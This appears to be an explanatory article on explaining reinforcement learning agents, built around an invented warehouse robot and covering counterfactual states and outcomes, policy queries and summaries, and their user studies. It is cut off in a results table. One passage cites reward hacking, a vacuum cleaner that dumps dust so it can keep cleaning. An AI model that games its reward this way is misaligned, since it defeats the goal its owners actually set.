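# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with counterfactuals, policy queries and policy summaries

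## Reinforcement learning agents and what can be explained about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward, which measures how good the immediate result was. Over many repetitions it learns a policy, a rule that gives its action in each situation. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, drive cars and control robots, and some are working on agents that would plan medical treatment. The policy in these systems is usually a neural network, so inspecting it reveals a great many numbers but no recognizable reasons for the agent's actions.

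Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make these agents understandable. Three of its techniques differ mainly in the questions they answer. Counterfactuals explain what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise, or what another action would have led to. Policy queries let users ask their own questions, such as when the agent waits, and answer them from the policy or from recordings of the agent's behaviour. Policy summaries show how the agent behaves overall, using a short selection of moments or a short description.

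### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

The usual mathematical description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as five parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, which are the descriptions of the situation that the agent bases its actions on, and A is the set of actions. The transition function P gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action, and on earlier history only as far as the state records it.

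At each time step t, the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, receives reward rₜ and moves to state sₜ₊₁. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Sometimes the agent sees only part of the state, as when a robot's camera cannot see around corners. What it does see is called an observation.

A policy, written π, can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. Training aims at a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

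rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the true Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state, but in practice the agent only has estimates of them.

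In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent corrects its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.6. If the target stays the same, closing nine-tenths of the gap takes 22 visits. An agent that rarely visits a state therefore has poor estimates for it, and no one can tell from the values alone that they are poor.

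Large problems have too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network approximates the Q-values instead. The best-known method is the deep Q-network. Other algorithms train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. Such an agent may not have a Q-value for each action, which makes it harder to apply explanation methods that take Q-values as input.

### An invented warehouse robot

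Consider a robot that carries parcels along a warehouse aisle. Its state consists of three predicates, which are named features that are either true or false. L means that the battery is low, P that a person is in the aisle, and C that the robot is carrying a parcel. States are written in the order LPC, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so 011 means that the battery is not low, a person is in the aisle, and the robot is carrying a parcel. The robot can go (drive down the aisle), wait, or charge. It earns reward for deliveries and receives large penalties for driving at people or running out of battery. In each state, its policy selects the action with the highest Q-value.

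| State (LPC) | Action | Share of time steps | Q(go) | Q(wait) | Q(charge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | go | 40% | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 001 | go | 35% | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 010 | wait | 6% | −10 | 6 | 5 |
| 011 | wait | 6% | −8 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | charge | 6% | −4 | −5 | 6 |
| 101 | charge | 5% | −3 | −4 | 6 |
| 110 | charge | 1.5% | −9 | −5 | 5 |
| 111 | go | 0.5% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Seven of the eight rows make sense. The robot charges when its battery is low, waits for people when the battery is fine, and otherwise continues its job. The last row shows a defect. When the battery is low, a parcel is on board and a person is in the aisle, the robot drives at the person. It met this state too rarely in training to learn the true values of its actions there, and the estimates show signs of this. They lie within 0.3 of each other, and the estimate for driving at the person is 5.0, compared with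 −10, −8 and −9 in the other three states with a person in the aisle. It should be similarly low here, because a low battery and a parcel do not make a collision any less bad.

Watching the robot is an unreliable way to find this out. It spends three-quarters of its time in the first two states, and an observer who looked at 100 steps picked at random would have about a 61% chance of never seeing state 111 (0.995 to the power of 100). Reading the table works, but only because it has eight rows. With thirty predicates, it would have more than a billion. The toy case is useful because the whole policy fits on a page, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

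### Why a policy is harder to explain than a prediction

In one respect, explaining an agent is no harder than explaining a classifier. A neural network that picks actions, like one that labels photographs, turns an input with many features into a single output. Tools built for classifiers can therefore explain an agent's choice in one state with little change, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers have applied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, to agents in this way. They have done the same with LIME and SHAP, two methods that score each input feature by its influence. For the warehouse robot in state 100, such a tool could show that the low battery tipped the choice towards charging.

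It could not show why a low battery should matter. Charging delivers no parcels, so its value of 6 comes from deliveries the robot will make later. The −4 for driving on comes from a breakdown that has not happened yet. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that an action may affect the next situation and every reward after that. The reasons for a choice can therefore lie many steps in the future.

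Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent must carry a key to the lock of the same colour, past icy squares with a small chance of a large penalty. The user asks why the agent moved right. One answer is that it picked up the blue key earlier, another is that the blue lock lies ahead, and a third is that it prefers speed to safety and will risk the ice. However, a policy that acts on the current state alone can respond to the past only through what the state records, in this case the key in hand. The earlier pickup therefore explains how the agent came to be there with a blue key, but not why it then moved right, though a user may well want to know both.

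A second difficulty is that a reinforcement learning agent is never given the correct action. A classifier trains on examples with correct labels, so a person can check its predictions against them. The agent instead gets a reward, which may be delayed, sparse, noisy or incomplete, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) describes supervised learning as trying to get the answer right and reinforcement learning as maximising a signal that stands for the goal. Maximising that signal can fail to achieve the goal. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning, an example of reward hacking. The explanation "It chose the action with the highest expected reward" would be accurate here, as it is for the warehouse robot in state 111, but it would not help the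 vacuum cleaner's owner.

An agent's action influences its next state, so over time its policy determines which situations it encounters. If the warehouse robot recharged its battery after every delivery, it would rarely reach the states in the bottom four rows of its table and would have little basis for acting in them. Most of machine learning, by contrast, assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed source. A classifier's label for one photograph, for example, does not affect which photograph comes next.

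Many explanation methods for classifiers search the training data for realistic alternatives to the case at hand, but Gajcin and Dusparic observe that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of a training data set. Recorded trajectories can serve as a substitute, but they over-represent the policy's most frequent behavior, so a method that relies on them will have the least data on the states the agent has rarely visited.

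### Kinds of explanation

Explanations are most commonly distinguished by scope. A local explanation concerns one decision in one state, such as why the robot charged in state 101, while a global explanation concerns behaviour across many states, such as the fact that the robot generally charges when its battery is low. Gajcin and Dusparic classify policy summaries as global, and most contrastive explanations (which compare the chosen action with an alternative) as local. Policy queries can be either, depending on what the user asks. Scope is relevant to two measures that help in comparing techniques: coverage (the share of the policy on which an explanation gives information) and fidelity (how often the explanation matches what the agent does).

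Approaches to explanation also differ in timing. Intrinsic explainability means building a policy that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree or a short program. Post-hoc methods explain a finished policy, typically a neural network. Counterfactuals, queries and summaries are mostly post-hoc.

The usual argument for using post-hoc explanations when readable policies are available is that readability reduces performance, and there is some evidence for this. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to copy a neural network's policy in a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward but had longer decision paths that were harder to follow, and the copy still performed worse than the original. (Such a copy, called a surrogate, is itself a post-hoc explanation, and where its choices differ from the network's, it explains only its own.) Readable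 policies don't always perform poorly, though. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports that decision trees which Silva and colleagues trained directly performed well compared with a small neural network, and that participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. The trade-off probably depends largely on whether the state already comes in readable features, because a tree is easy to read when it tests three predicates but not when it tests raw pixels.

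*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which adapts a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In state 111, the behaviour is to drive on and the outcome is a robot heading into a person, but the prediction is a Q-value of 5.0, which does not reflect that outcome. An explanation based on the Q-values would describe the prediction accurately but give the user a false idea of the outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic raise a similar concern about summary methods that rely on value estimates, since the estimates are only the agent's approximations.

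### How surveys divide the field

There is no agreed way to classify methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents. The scope and timing labels come from work on explaining classifiers and are still commonly used. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, sorts the literature by these labels and gives counterfactual methods as an example of a local technique. Qing and colleagues think the labels fit reinforcement learning poorly because they ignore its main components, such as the reward and the policy. They sort methods into four groups by the component each one explains: the agent's decision-making model, the reward, the state, and the way a task breaks down into subtasks. Counterfactual explanations belong to the first group.

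Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how. A method can explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. His survey, which covers papers up to 2024, counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, with some papers counted more than once. He suspects that sequences are neglected because the field inherited its approach from research on classifiers, whose decisions don't form sequences, so a method explains either one decision or the whole model.

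This scheme puts work on counterfactuals in several places. Saulières files five works under single actions that generate a counterfactual state, one close to the real state in which the agent would act differently. The six works that compare the agent's run with an alternative run go under sequences. Policy summaries have their own heading, with 29 works, but policy queries do not. PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" questions, appears among visual tools, and a method by Boggess and colleagues for checking a user's proposed plan against the policies of several agents appears in a chapter on neighbouring fields.

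The surveys can classify the same method differently. Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graph groups similar states into nodes and gives the probabilities of moving between them. Gajcin and Dusparic list it as interpretable by design, but Saulières lists it as a surrogate for an existing policy. Saulières seems to be right, since the method needs a finished policy as input.

The division into local and global explanations is still the most convenient one for comparing counterfactuals, queries and summaries, because it reflects how much of a policy a user sees. Most researchers have not checked whether users then understand the agent any better. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 report a user study of their method.

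## Counterfactual states and the smallest change that alters an action

One way to explain why the warehouse robot is charging is to show a counterfactual state, a slightly different situation in which it would have done something else. If the only difference is a full battery, the user can infer that the low battery mattered. The idea comes from research on classifiers, where the usual example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what change to the application would have got it approved.

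### The optimisation problem

Suppose the policy π chooses action a in state s. The task is to find the state s′ that solves

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) ≠ a

where d is some measure of the distance between two states. A user with a particular alternative in mind can replace the constraint with π(s′) = a′. When states consist of predicates, the obvious distance is the number of predicates that differ.

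In state 110, the battery is low, a person is in the aisle, the robot has no parcel, and it charges. Three states are one change away. Removing the person gives 100, where the robot still charges. Raising the battery level gives 010, where it waits, and adding a parcel gives 111, where it drives at the person. The last two tie for the smallest change that alters the action, but they would give a user opposite impressions. State 010 suggests a sensible robot that charges because it needs to, while 111 exposes the defect in the policy. The optimisation problem favours neither, so what the user sees depends on how the program breaks ties, which might depend on the order in which it flips the predicates.

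With images or continuous measurements a program can't list the neighbours, so it minimises a loss function instead. Gajcin and Dusparic trace this approach to Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the following loss for classifiers:

L = λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, x′ is the candidate and y′ is the output the user wants. The first term is small when f(x′) is close to y′, the second is small when x′ is close to x, and λ sets the balance between them.

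Minimising this loss can give a candidate that changes many features or could never occur, so later work added requirements. Sparsity means changing few features, which is meant to keep the explanation short and easier to follow. Data manifold closeness, or plausibility, means staying near real examples, and Dandl and colleagues measure it as the distance to the nearest observed one. Actionability rules out changes that the user can't make, such as a different age. Causality rules out combinations such as a new master's degree with no time spent earning it. The basic requirement, that the output changes, is called validity.

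Adding a plausibility term changes the answer for the warehouse robot. Suppose the program minimises d(s, s′) − μ ln p(s′), where p(s′) is the share of time steps that the robot spends in s′ and μ is a weight. State 010 then scores 1 + 2.8μ and state 111 scores 1 + 5.3μ, so any positive weight breaks the tie in favour of 010. Once μ exceeds 0.53, the answer becomes 000, which is two changes away but is where the robot spends 40% of its time. With a positive weight, the program never selects state 111 because the robot rarely visits it, which is also why its Q-values are wrong.

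It helps if the user names the alternative action. If the user asks what would make the robot go, 111 is the only answer at distance 1, but even then 000 replaces it when μ is above about 0.23.

### Why closeness is different in a sequential task

Distance between features is a reasonable guide to how hard it would be to change a loan application, but Gajcin and Dusparic argue that it is a poor guide for an agent, which gets from one state to another by acting. Two states can have almost identical features and still be many steps apart. There may be no path between them, as when the counterfactual moves the agent's goal to the next square of a grid but no action can move the goal. A path may also exist but depend on a series of unlikely events.

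They therefore want to redefine proximity to account for the steps between two states, and actionability to respect whatever the environment's rules hold fixed. Recourse, the sequence of actions that leads from s to s′, should use only actions that the environment offers. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, the answer to "Why didn't you attack?" might be that attacking becomes the best choice once the player has built an army. The causal rules linking a loan applicant's income, age and education are rarely available, but a simulated environment contains its own rules, and any state an agent reaches by acting in it obeys them.

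They also object that existing methods vary only the features of the state and consider only the next action. They list five things that might have had to differ for the agent to behave differently: the features, the goal, the preference between objectives, an outside event, and the social expectations on the agent. The result might be a different action, plan or whole policy, which makes fifteen kinds of counterfactual. The methods they reviewed produce only one of these. For example, if an autonomous taxi takes a detour, a passenger may well want to know that it is collecting someone else first, but would have little use for an explanation based on the steering angle.

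This point about what users want to know is fair, but it applies only to some agents. A fixed policy responds only to its input. If the taxi's input includes its current goal, the goal is one more feature to vary. If it doesn't, as with the warehouse robot, "a different goal" can only mean a different policy, and comparing policies is a separate problem. The argument about distance, however, applies to every agent that acts in sequence.

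### Drawing counterfactual images for Atari agents

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) introduced the first method for deep reinforcement learning agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their agents play Atari games from the screen image, so there are no predicates to flip. They trained neural networks to generate the counterfactual image because the most similar recorded frame in which the agent acted differently was sometimes quite different from the original, even with 25 million frames to choose from.

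The method first splits the agent's network into two parts. The first part, A, turns the image s into 256 numbers, z, and the second, the last layer, turns z into action probabilities, π(z). A separate encoder compresses the image into 16 numbers. A generator then redraws the image from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.

Without a further constraint, the generator would not use the action probabilities, because the 16 numbers can hold all the information required to draw the scene. So Olson and colleagues train a third network, the discriminator, to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and train the encoder to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The encoder learns to leave out the information that the agent's choice depends on, and the generator has to recover it from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities then redraws the parts of the scene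 relevant to the action and keeps the rest the same.

Simply setting the desired action's probability to 1 can give poor images, since the agent may never produce such an output. A fourth component, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, avoids this by compressing z into 128 numbers arranged so that nearby points correspond to realistic internal states of the agent. Starting from the point for the real state, gradient descent looks for

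z* = argmin ‖z′ − E(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D(z′), a′))

where E compresses z, D restores it, and z′ ranges over the compressed points. The first term keeps the answer close to the original and the second falls as the desired action a′ becomes more probable. The restored z* gives a new set of action probabilities, and the generator combines these with the original 16 numbers to draw s′.

Distance is measured in the agent's internal representation, which is sensible because two frames that differ by a few pixels may be very different to the agent. The weakness is in the last step, because no part of the training checks that the agent chooses a′ when it receives the finished picture.

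The images also have visible faults. One image for the game Seaquest contains two submarines, although no frame in the training data does, and small objects such as shots sometimes vanish. Thirty people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The counterfactuals averaged 4.00, compared with 4.97 for real frames and 1.93 for frames from a stripped-down version of the method.

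### Spotting a flawed agent

To test whether such images are useful, Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one normally and the other with the part of the screen showing its own ship masked. Sixty people who were not machine learning experts each played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and what it could not see. They then studied 20 frames, ten from each agent, each shown with a counterfactual and coloured highlights marking the differences, and ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. After seeing a chart of their ticks, they answered the original questions again. Half saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw the nearest recorded frame.

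| Participants who | Generated images, before | Generated images, after | Recorded frames, before | Recorded frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| also named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% is not statistically significant, and guessing would identify the flaw 12.5% of the time. Still, the group shown the less realistic images did much better than the other group. The recorded frames were perfect pictures of the game, but they often differed from the original in many places, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

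The rest of the display probably contributed to the result. Participants said they relied heavily on the highlights and the final chart, and no group saw those without counterfactuals. The flaw also suited the method, because the ship stayed where it was in every counterfactual generated for the flawed agent, so participants only had to notice which object never changed. The warehouse robot's defect is different because the robot takes account of all three predicates and still chooses badly for one combination of them.

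### Treating each action as a style of image

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed the earlier method's counterfactual images back to the agents and found that only 17% to 28% of the images led to the intended action. Their own method makes the action part of the training target. It groups recorded frames by the action the agent takes in them and treats each group as a category of image. Generating a counterfactual then means translating a frame from one category to another, much like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. StarGAN, an existing network for such translations, can do this.

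The generator receives a frame and a target action and outputs a new frame. Training penalises the generator when a discriminator classifies the new frame as fake, or predicts that the agent would take an action other than the target there. A third penalty applies when translating the new frame back to the original action fails to recover the original frame, which discourages needless changes. The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, not access to the agent's internals.

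Huber and colleagues also clean the recordings by discarding random exploratory moves and duplicates, and by removing examples of common actions until they are as frequent as the rare ones. For one Pacman agent, skipping these steps lowered validity from 59% to 45%.

Validity ranged from 46% to 70% across five agents, which was much better than before, but the method still failed in roughly a third to a half of cases. One cause may be that the generator trains against the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action rather than the agent itself. Another may be that the agent's input contains no motion, because the agents act on four consecutive frames but the generator produces only one, which the test copies four times.

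Participants in the user study had a harder task than spotting a blind spot. The three Pacman agents had been trained on different rewards: the normal game score, power pills only, or a point for every step survived. The 81 participants included in the analysis saw five frames from each agent and had to pick out the object that mattered most to it. Those who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 correct out of 3, those with the older method 1.18, and those with the new one 1.65. The new method's advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant. So people learned something from these pictures, even though test results for the same three agents suggest that roughly half of the pictures would not produce the action written above them.

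What the participants learned did not help them choose which agent should play on their behalf, whether the goal was to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of Pacman, since an aggressive player can outscore one that lives longer. Participants who received no explanation were more satisfied than those who saw the older method's images, and people in both counterfactual groups complained of visual artefacts.

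### Searching among states the agent can reach

Neither image method knows whether the agent could get from the real state to the drawn one. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, put their earlier argument into practice by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from s to a suitable s′. They score a sequence A by

L = αR + βF + γS

and low values are better. R, for reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. F, for fidelity, is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would choose those actions, with the probabilities calculated from its Q-values. S, for stochastic certainty, is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose a′ at the end of the sequence, estimated from ten simulated runs. The Greek letters are weights.

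The program builds a tree with the real state at its root and an edge for each action. At every iteration it picks a promising or little-explored branch, tries all the actions there, scores the new states and passes the scores back up the tree. After 300 iterations it discards the states in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the best remaining state.

For the warehouse robot, this favours the uninformative answer. Suppose parcels are loaded at the far end of the aisle. From 110, charging leads to 010 if the person stays put, but to reach 111 the robot must first drive on. Converting the Q-values of 5, −5 and −9 into probabilities with the softmax function, as RACCER does, gives charging a probability of 0.99995 and driving a probability of less than one in a million. F is then almost 0 for the first path and almost 1 for the second, so RACCER returns 010 when any change of action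 is acceptable. Gajcin and Dusparic chose this preference deliberately, because they want to give users advice that is possible to follow and typical of the agent. Someone looking for defects needs to see atypical states instead, because an agent's worst decisions may lie in states that its normal behaviour avoids.

RACCER was tested against GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees regrow in its way. All of RACCER's counterfactuals in this game were possible under the rules and all were valid, against 76% and 58% for GANterfactual-RL. Both perfect scores follow from the design, because RACCER only visits states that the game produces and filters out the invalid ones. The drawback is that it sometimes finds no counterfactual. It returned one in 75.4% of the dragon game's test cases and 80.75% of those in the other game, Frozen Lake. Most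 of the failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take, and in those cases the lack of an answer is informative if the program gives the user the reason.

In a user study, 121 people saw counterfactuals from either RACCER or GANterfactual-RL and then predicted the agent's action in new states. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a small but statistically significant difference. When asked to choose between a thrifty agent and a hasty one, the groups scored 53.17% and 58.62% respectively. These scores did not differ reliably, and both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

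### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

All of these tests used games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tried the methods on something closer to a practical task, a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The simulation is a self-adaptive system, which means it changes its own behaviour as conditions change. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. The agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations.

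They adapted GANterfactual-RL to work without images and tested it alongside three versions of RACCER. One version uses the tree search, and the other two use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate action sequences. Of those two, RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for changes to the agent's recent past. The task for each method was to explain 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

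| Method | Features changed | Plausible states | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 69% | 82% | under 1 millisecond, after about 16 hours of training |
| RACCER, tree search | 31% | 100% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 57% | 100% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 59% | 100% | 71 seconds |

Every method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, but the criterion was lenient. Any change of action counted, and because the number of bikes is part of the action, moving seven bikes instead of eight would be enough. A state was plausible if it met three conditions on station capacity, such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for. Nearly a fifth of the states from GANterfactual-RL broke at least one of these conditions.

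The most discouraging results are in the column for changed features. Even the best method altered about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. Some of that is unavoidable for RACCER, because in a simulation that moves forward in time, features such as the weather change whatever the agent does. But a user who sees a dozen differences at once can't tell which of them changed the decision, which is what a small change was meant to show. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. Each method also gave only one counterfactual per state, leaving out any equally good alternatives.

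### Listing every nearest answer

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, return to the original problem and solve it exactly for deterministic policies with discrete states. The user describes each state as a list of factors, and the distance between two states is the sum of the distances between their factors. For a numerical factor, such as a position on a grid, the distance is the size of the difference. For a categorical factor, such as a colour, it is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they don't.

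The program starts at s and queries the policy for its action in each neighbouring state, one unit of change away. If the action is the same, the program moves on to that state's neighbours, and if it differs, the program records a counterfactual and stops searching in that direction. The search can't miss a nearest counterfactual, because every state closer to s shares the original action. It returns all the nearest counterfactuals together, without needing access to the policy's inner workings or an approximation of the policy.

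Starting from 110, the search finds that the robot also charges in 100 and, one step further, in 101. These three states form what Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region, the connected set of states around s in which the action stays the same. The states bordering the region are 010, 111, 000 and 001. The first two are at distance 1 from 110, so the program reports both, and the defect appears without any tie-breaking. The method treats 111 only as a hypothetical variation of 110, whether or not the robot could get from one to the other.

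The size of the region is also informative, but a small region can mean either a confused policy or an exact one. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, a half-trained agent drove away from its passenger in one state, and the region there contained only that state. After full training, the agent drove the right way and the region had grown to 125 states. But where the correct action was to pick up the passenger, the region shrank from 9 states before training to 3 afterwards, because picking up is right only in a precise position. The region around the warehouse robot's state 111 contains only that state, which justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a defect.

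The exactness also depends on the user's choice of factors. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery appeared as a percentage, with "low" meaning below 20. Getting from 12% to 20% would then be a change of 8 units, while adding a parcel would still be a change of 1. The tie would disappear and 111 would be the only nearest counterfactual. The policy is the same in both descriptions, so the ranking partly reflects how the user chose to describe the state. Raw pixels make poor factors, and large regions take a long time to search. A shortened version of the program stops after the first layer of counterfactuals, so it finds the nearest ones but not the full region.

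### Knowing what changes an action without knowing why

Even a complete and correct list of nearest counterfactuals doesn't explain why the action changes. Huber and colleagues show a Pacman agent that avoids the shortest path to a pill when a ghost is nearby and takes that path when the ghost is gone. This rules out the explanation that the agent had failed to recognise the path. They take this as a sign that the agent fears the ghost, which is probably right, but the pictures show only that the ghost affects which path the agent takes, not what the agent expects to happen if it meets one.

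The gap is wider for the warehouse robot. It waits for people when it has a parcel and a good battery, and it drives on in state 111 only because its Q-values there are wrong. But a user who learns that loading a parcel changes the robot's action from "charge" to "go" might conclude that it puts deliveries ahead of safety. A counterfactual state looks the same whether the policy has learned a rule or made an error, so telling the two apart requires some account of what would follow from each action.

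## Counterfactual outcomes of other actions and other policies

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the same state. If a user asks what would have happened had the robot waited, the explanation compares the outcome of waiting with the outcome of the action the robot took. Some methods change a single action, while others change a sequence of actions or the whole policy.

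### What the agent expects and what would happen

The quickest way to compare two actions is to read their Q-values. In state 111, where the warehouse robot drives at a person, going has a Q-value of 5.0 and waiting has 4.8. An explanation based on these values would be that the robot drives on because this earns slightly more than waiting, which makes the defect look like correct behavior.

A simulation gives a different answer. The program puts a simulated robot in state 111, lets it go, and shows it hitting the person. It then resets the simulation and makes the robot wait. The person leaves, so the robot is now in state 101 and goes to charge. The robot still uses its Q-values to choose each action after the first, but the simulator's rules determine what those actions cause.

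Comparing the agent's Q-values, which are the returns it expects, with the simulated returns helps to show whether the robot puts deliveries ahead of safety or has made an error. Suppose the simulated runs that begin with going earn an average return of −9, in line with the Q-values for going in the other states with a person in the aisle. The robot's Q-value for going in this state was 5.0, so its estimate is wrong. If the runs had earned about 5.0 despite the collision, the estimate would be right and the fault would lie in a reward function that penalizes collisions too little.

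A Q-value gives only the total reward an agent expects, not the events it expects along the way. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that it is impossible in general to recover those events from the values after training. In their example, an agent can take an upper or a lower route, each leading to a reward of 2. The starting state is worth 2 either way, so its value doesn't show which route the agent expects to follow. Someone with the full table of Q-values and the rules of the environment could trace a route by following the best action from state to state, but that would be another simulation, and it wouldn't show what experience the estimate came from.

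Their solution is to record the expected events during training. Alongside each Q-value, the program keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there. After every step, it updates the map in the same way as the Q-value:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1ₛ,ₐ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here 1ₛ,ₐ adds one visit to the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing gives exactly Q(s, a) if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. With neural networks, the match is only approximate.

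Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. The second agent's belief maps gave too much weight to going over 21, which explained why it stopped drawing cards early. A belief map for the warehouse robot might show that the 5.0 in state 111 comes from a few lucky visits that ended in deliveries. However, no one can add a belief map to an agent that has already finished training.

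### Turning the user's question into a policy

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let the user choose the alternative in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Despite the title, the consequences come from a simulation and not from the agent's own estimates. The user might ask, "Why do you move up and then right instead of moving right until you hit a wall?" The program turns the second half of the question, called the foil, into a policy by adjusting the Q-values:

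Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the learned values, and Q_I adds a bonus to the actions that the user asked about. If the user asks why the warehouse robot didn't wait in state 111, a bonus of just over 0.2 is enough to give waiting the highest value. The bonus shrinks by a factor of exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from that state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. A larger σ makes this take longer. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a bonus to forcing the user's actions because the agent can then depart from the user's plan when another action is worth much more.

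The program then simulates both policies and uses classifiers trained in advance to translate the results into concepts the user knows, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". Finally, it removes everything the two futures have in common. In the robot example, only "hits the person" remains from the future in which the robot goes.

That answer depends on how the simulation handles uncertain outcomes and where its transition model comes from. When outcomes are uncertain, the program can follow the most probable transition at each step. If people jump out of the way 60% of the time, the most probable future contains no collision, and the explanation makes driving on look harmless. If no simulator exists, the program can learn its transition model from data. A model learned from the robot's own experience would have few examples of state 111, so it could be wrong in the same place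 as the Q-values.

In a survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for a small grid game and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations that gave plenty of information, and to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action. But the best next move in the game was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The survey measured only people's preferences and didn't test their understanding.

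### Showing two futures side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the outcome of an alternative action as a video. COViz runs the agent in a simulator. At every state, it forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps, and records the result. It then restores the original state and continues with the action the agent preferred. In the user studies, each alternative lasted seven steps and the program ran 200 simulations for each agent. Viewers saw the agent's car in green on a motorway, and a red rectangle moving away from it showed where the car would have gone after the second-best action.

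For the warehouse robot in state 111, the second-best action is waiting, so COViz would show the collision beside the safe alternative. But the user would have to look at that state first. To choose states for a short summary, COViz scores each one by

|V(s^p) − V(s^q)|

where s^p and s^q are the last states of the two runs and V is the agent's own estimate of a state's value. The formula ignores rewards and penalties along the way. If the robot ended both runs charging in state 101, both last states would have a value of 6 and the score would be 0, even though one run included a collision. The videos themselves don't depend on the agent's estimates of the outcome, but this method of selecting them does.

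Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards mattered more to each agent. The studies compared COViz, reward decomposition and a combination of the two. Reward decomposition uses bars to show how much each type of reward contributes to a Q-value.

| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
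|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent only | 31% correct | not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

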